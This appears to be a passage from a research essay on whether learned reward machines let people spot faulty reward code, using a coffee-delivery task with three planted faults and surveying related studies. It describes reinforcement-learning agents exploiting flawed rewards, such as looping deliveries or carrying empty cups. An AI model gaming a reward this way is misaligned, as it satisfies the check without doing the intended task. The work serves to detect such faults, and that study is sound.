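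*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes the same limit in robots that plan from formal task descriptions. The plans are correct relative to the description and to how its terms refer to objects in the world. Somebody still has to check whether both express what the user wanted.

The opposing argument is that, even if all of this is true, the copy is an advantage because it puts the fault in a form that a person can check. Reward code may be spread over several functions and depend on variables that other parts of a simulator change, and a neural network that computes rewards may have millions of parameters. The coffee machine, by contrast, has three states and six arrows. *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (2016) adds that a reader can follow an automaton's computation by hand, one symbol at a time, and use it to generate example sequences. Many engineers also know such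 diagrams from designing systems.

Both arguments imply that the machine will contain the fault, but they differ on whether anybody will notice it. The answer varies among three faults planted in the coffee task.

### A paying loop

If the reward code fails to record the first delivery, every delivery gives a reward of 1, and the two-state machine that was a wrong guess in the original task becomes correct.

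| State | Label | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$, no coffee | $c$ | 0 | $u_1$ |
| $u_0$, no coffee | $o$ | 0 | $u_0$ |
| $u_1$, carrying coffee | $c$ | 0 | $u_1$ |
| $u_1$, carrying coffee | $o$ | 1 | $u_0$ |

The agent can go from $u_0$ to $u_1$ and back any number of times, and receives a reward of 1 each time. A reader who knows that only the first delivery should count can spot this loop. However, the faulty machine is smaller than the correct one, which has an extra state for "delivered", so a reader who looks only for unnecessary states and arrows would find none.

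The loop does not prove that the code is faulty, either. Three short traces are enough to make this the only two-state machine that fits: $(c,o,o)$ with rewards $(0,1,0)$, $(c,c,o)$ with rewards $(0,0,1)$, and $(o,o)$ with rewards $(0,0)$. None of them contains a second delivery, so correct code would produce the same traces and the learner would return the same loop. To find out whether the code or the learner is responsible, someone has to run $c,o,c,o$ and check whether the last step earns a reward.

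### An empty cup

Suppose the coffee sensor also fires when the agent picks up an empty cup, and the reward code relies on the same sensor. Bringing an empty cup to the office gives the trace $(c,o)$ with rewards $(0,1)$, the same as a real delivery. The learner returns the correct three-state machine, but the agent learns to bring whichever cup is closest. The diagram does not show this fault because the vocabulary has no proposition for a full cup.

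When the reward code and the labelling function share a sensor, they also share its errors, so no contradiction appears to reveal the fault. If a person at the office gave the reward instead, an exact learner would encounter the same contradiction as with a missing event.

### A bonus that the agent never earned

In the last case, the code contains a bonus of 5 for picking up coffee three times in a row, perhaps left over from a test. The stored traces contain at most two pickups in a row, and the second earns nothing and does not undo the first. The smallest machine therefore keeps the agent in $u_1$ and predicts a reward of 0 for the third pickup.

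If the agent never picked up a second coffee, the solver has to fill in the arrow for that event arbitrarily, and the learned machine may show a reward that the code does not give. An ordinary diagram doesn't show which arrows were tested, so it would help to draw the untested ones differently.

This fault is easier to find in the code, where the bonus is written down. The learned machine will include the bonus only if the agent happens to earn it, which produces a counterexample.

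### What a reader needs

Let $R(\sigma)$ be the rewards that the code pays on the label sequence $\sigma$, $H(\sigma)$ those that the learned machine predicts, and $I(\sigma)$ those that the designer intended. The diagram exposes a real fault if it leads the reader to a sequence for which

$$H(\sigma)=R(\sigma)\neq I(\sigma).$$

A learned machine can reveal a faulty reward only if the fault concerns which sequences of events earn which rewards. If the machine outputs reward functions instead of numbers, a mistake inside one of those functions is as hard to see in the diagram as in the code.

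The vocabulary must also be able to express the fault. In the empty-cup example, two episodes with the same labels should receive different rewards, so $I(\sigma)$ has no single value to compare with the machine's prediction.

The agent must have produced the relevant sequence, since nothing guarantees that $H(\sigma)=R(\sigma)$ on sequences outside the traces. The three-in-a-row bonus fails this condition.

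Finally, the reader must know the intended reward and understand the environment. *Expectation Alignment* describes a person who is confused about what some buttons do. Any reward function that leads the agent to the outcome this person wants looks wrong to them. A reader with the same confusion would reject an accurate diagram of a reward that works.

A diagram with no visible fault is therefore weak evidence that the reward is sound. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) similarly warns that its own inspection methods can reveal problems but may also give engineers a false sense of security.

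### Finding hidden triggers

*Detecting Hidden Triggers*, by Gregory Hyde and Eugene Santos, uses a learned machine to find what a reward depends on, without a given vocabulary. The method looks for reward conflicts, which are steps with the same position, action and next position but different rewards. In the coffee task, the same move into the office sometimes earns a reward and sometimes doesn't. An integer program assigns machine states to all the steps in the traces so that no conflict remains. It starts with two states, adds more only if needed, and minimizes the number of raw transitions that change the machine's state. These transitions are the hidden triggers, and stepping onto the coffee square would be one.

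If the agent can see a cup's contents only when picking it up, this approach could reveal that an empty cup also earns the reward. Picking up a full cup and picking up an empty one would be separate triggers, and a reader could see that both lead to the state in which reaching the office earns the reward. If the agent never observes the contents, the learned machine won't reveal the fault.

In four OfficeWorld tasks with ten trials each, the agent learned to act optimally without being given the machine or the events. For the coffee-and-mail task, the learned machines averaged about 3.2 states, because the agent sometimes settled on one order for fetching the two items and needed fewer states. A reader of such a machine could wrongly conclude that only this order earns reward.

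To speed up the search, Hyde and Santos also barred machines from returning to a state they had left. This restriction would turn the rewarded loop into a chain with two states per delivery, so an episode with ten deliveries would need about twenty states. The fault would then be harder to recognise and the machine much harder to learn.

Delayed rewards cause a similar difficulty. In another experiment, an agent had to cook, eat and leave the house, and received rewards along the way. The solver took 4.4 seconds on average to learn the machine. When the agent received only a total reward on leaving, the solver took 1,103 seconds. On a longer task that included washing up, it took 154 seconds with rewards along the way. With only the total, it ran for more than 100,000 seconds without reaching a stable solution.

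Hyde and Santos call the learned machines inherently more interpretable than raw histories. None of their three experiments asked people to read one.

### How well people find faults

In network security, researchers have looked for faults in programs by inspecting learned automata that describe how the programs respond to messages. In *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations* (2015), de Ruiter and Poll applied a version of L* to nine programs that implement TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. They examined the learned machines by eye and found new security flaws in three programs. In Java's implementation, for example, an extra path skipped the message that switches on encryption, so the server accepted unencrypted data.

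De Ruiter and Poll report that superfluous states and paths are easy to see, but that deciding whether an attacker could exploit them is the hardest part. Their method would miss mistakes in how a program parses a message, which resemble the empty cup. It would also miss a backdoor that opens after the same message has arrived 100 times, which resembles the coffee bonus.

Fiterău-Broştean, Jonsson and colleagues (2023), in *Automata-Based Automated Detection of State Machine Bugs in Protocol Implementations*, show how many flaws people can miss when they read learned models. They wrote small automata that each describe one kind of bug. A program searched the learned models for matching sequences, then ran those sequences on the real software to rule out false alarms. In ten versions of server software that researchers had already inspected by eye, it found all 22 known flaws and seven new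 ones, so the researchers had found at most 76% of the flaws. Some learned models of protocol software have hundreds of states, so people may do better with a small reward machine.

Experiments with written task rules are less encouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people rules, written in signal temporal logic, for a team in a grid-based game of capture the flag. Participants chose one of three answers about whether every plan that followed the rules would win, and were right 45% of the time on average. When the rules allowed the team to lose, participants were wrong more often than right, because they tended to approve whatever they saw. Translating the formulas into English or decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were equally confident when they were wrong.

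*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up in which 55 participants chose between two answers and were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants who had to construct example routes before answering took about twice as long but were not significantly more accurate. This time, faulty rules were not significantly harder to judge than sound ones. Neither study used state diagrams, which may be easier to follow than temporal logic, but the results are a reason to test claims of readability before relying on them.

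### Comparing the machine with the intent

A designer can apply the approach of Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues to a reward machine without specifying the whole task, by writing down a rule that the reward should never break. For the coffee task, a three-state automaton could track the rewards and signal a fault at the second one. A program would run this automaton alongside the two-state machine, as PEC does with two models, and return $c,o,c,o$, a sequence that triggers the fault. The agent could then try this sequence in the environment to determine whether the reward code is faulty or the learned machine is wrong.

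The REMAP algorithm could also learn the second machine in such a comparison from a person's preferences. Hsiung and colleagues call two machines order-respecting equivalent if they rank all sequences the same way, whatever rewards they assign. Code that gives a reward of 10 instead of 1 for the first delivery would pass this test, but code that rewards every delivery would fail, because it ranks the last step of $c,o,c,o$ as highly as the last step of $c,o$, while the person ranks it lower.

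A machine learned from demonstrations needs a different test. Shehab and colleagues showed that demonstrations identify a machine only up to policy equivalence, so comparing rewards arrow by arrow would flag differences that don't affect the best policy. A fairer test would be to compute the best policy for each machine and find where the two policies first diverge. If the code rewards every delivery, they diverge after the first one, when the agent goes back for more coffee and the expert has no reason to. But a difference could also come from a mistake by the expert, so a person would still have to decide which machine is wrong.

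### An experiment with planted faults

No published experiment appears to have measured how often people find planted reward faults by reading a learned machine. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) noted that there was no comprehensive way to assess how well people understand a reward function.

A suitable experiment would give each participant a written description of a task and show them the reward code, a learned machine, or both. Half of the rewards would contain a planted fault like those in the coffee task. The machines would have to be learned from an agent's traces, with any arbitrary arrows left in, because a machine derived from the code would not contain the learner's mistakes. Participants would judge whether the reward matches the description and, if it doesn't, give a sequence of events that demonstrates the fault. The experimenters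 could then run that sequence to check the answer.

Researchers would have to count missed faults and false alarms separately, since a participant who approved every reward would be right half the time. If each person judged one faulty reward, distinguishing a 70% detection rate from a 50% rate would require about 93 people per group, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. An automatic search with written rules would provide another comparison.

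If the analysis of the three faults is right, the diagram should help most with finding the loop that gives reward, especially when the code is long. People who see the code should be better at finding the unearned bonus. Neither group should find the empty cup unless the experimenters also let them test the sensor.
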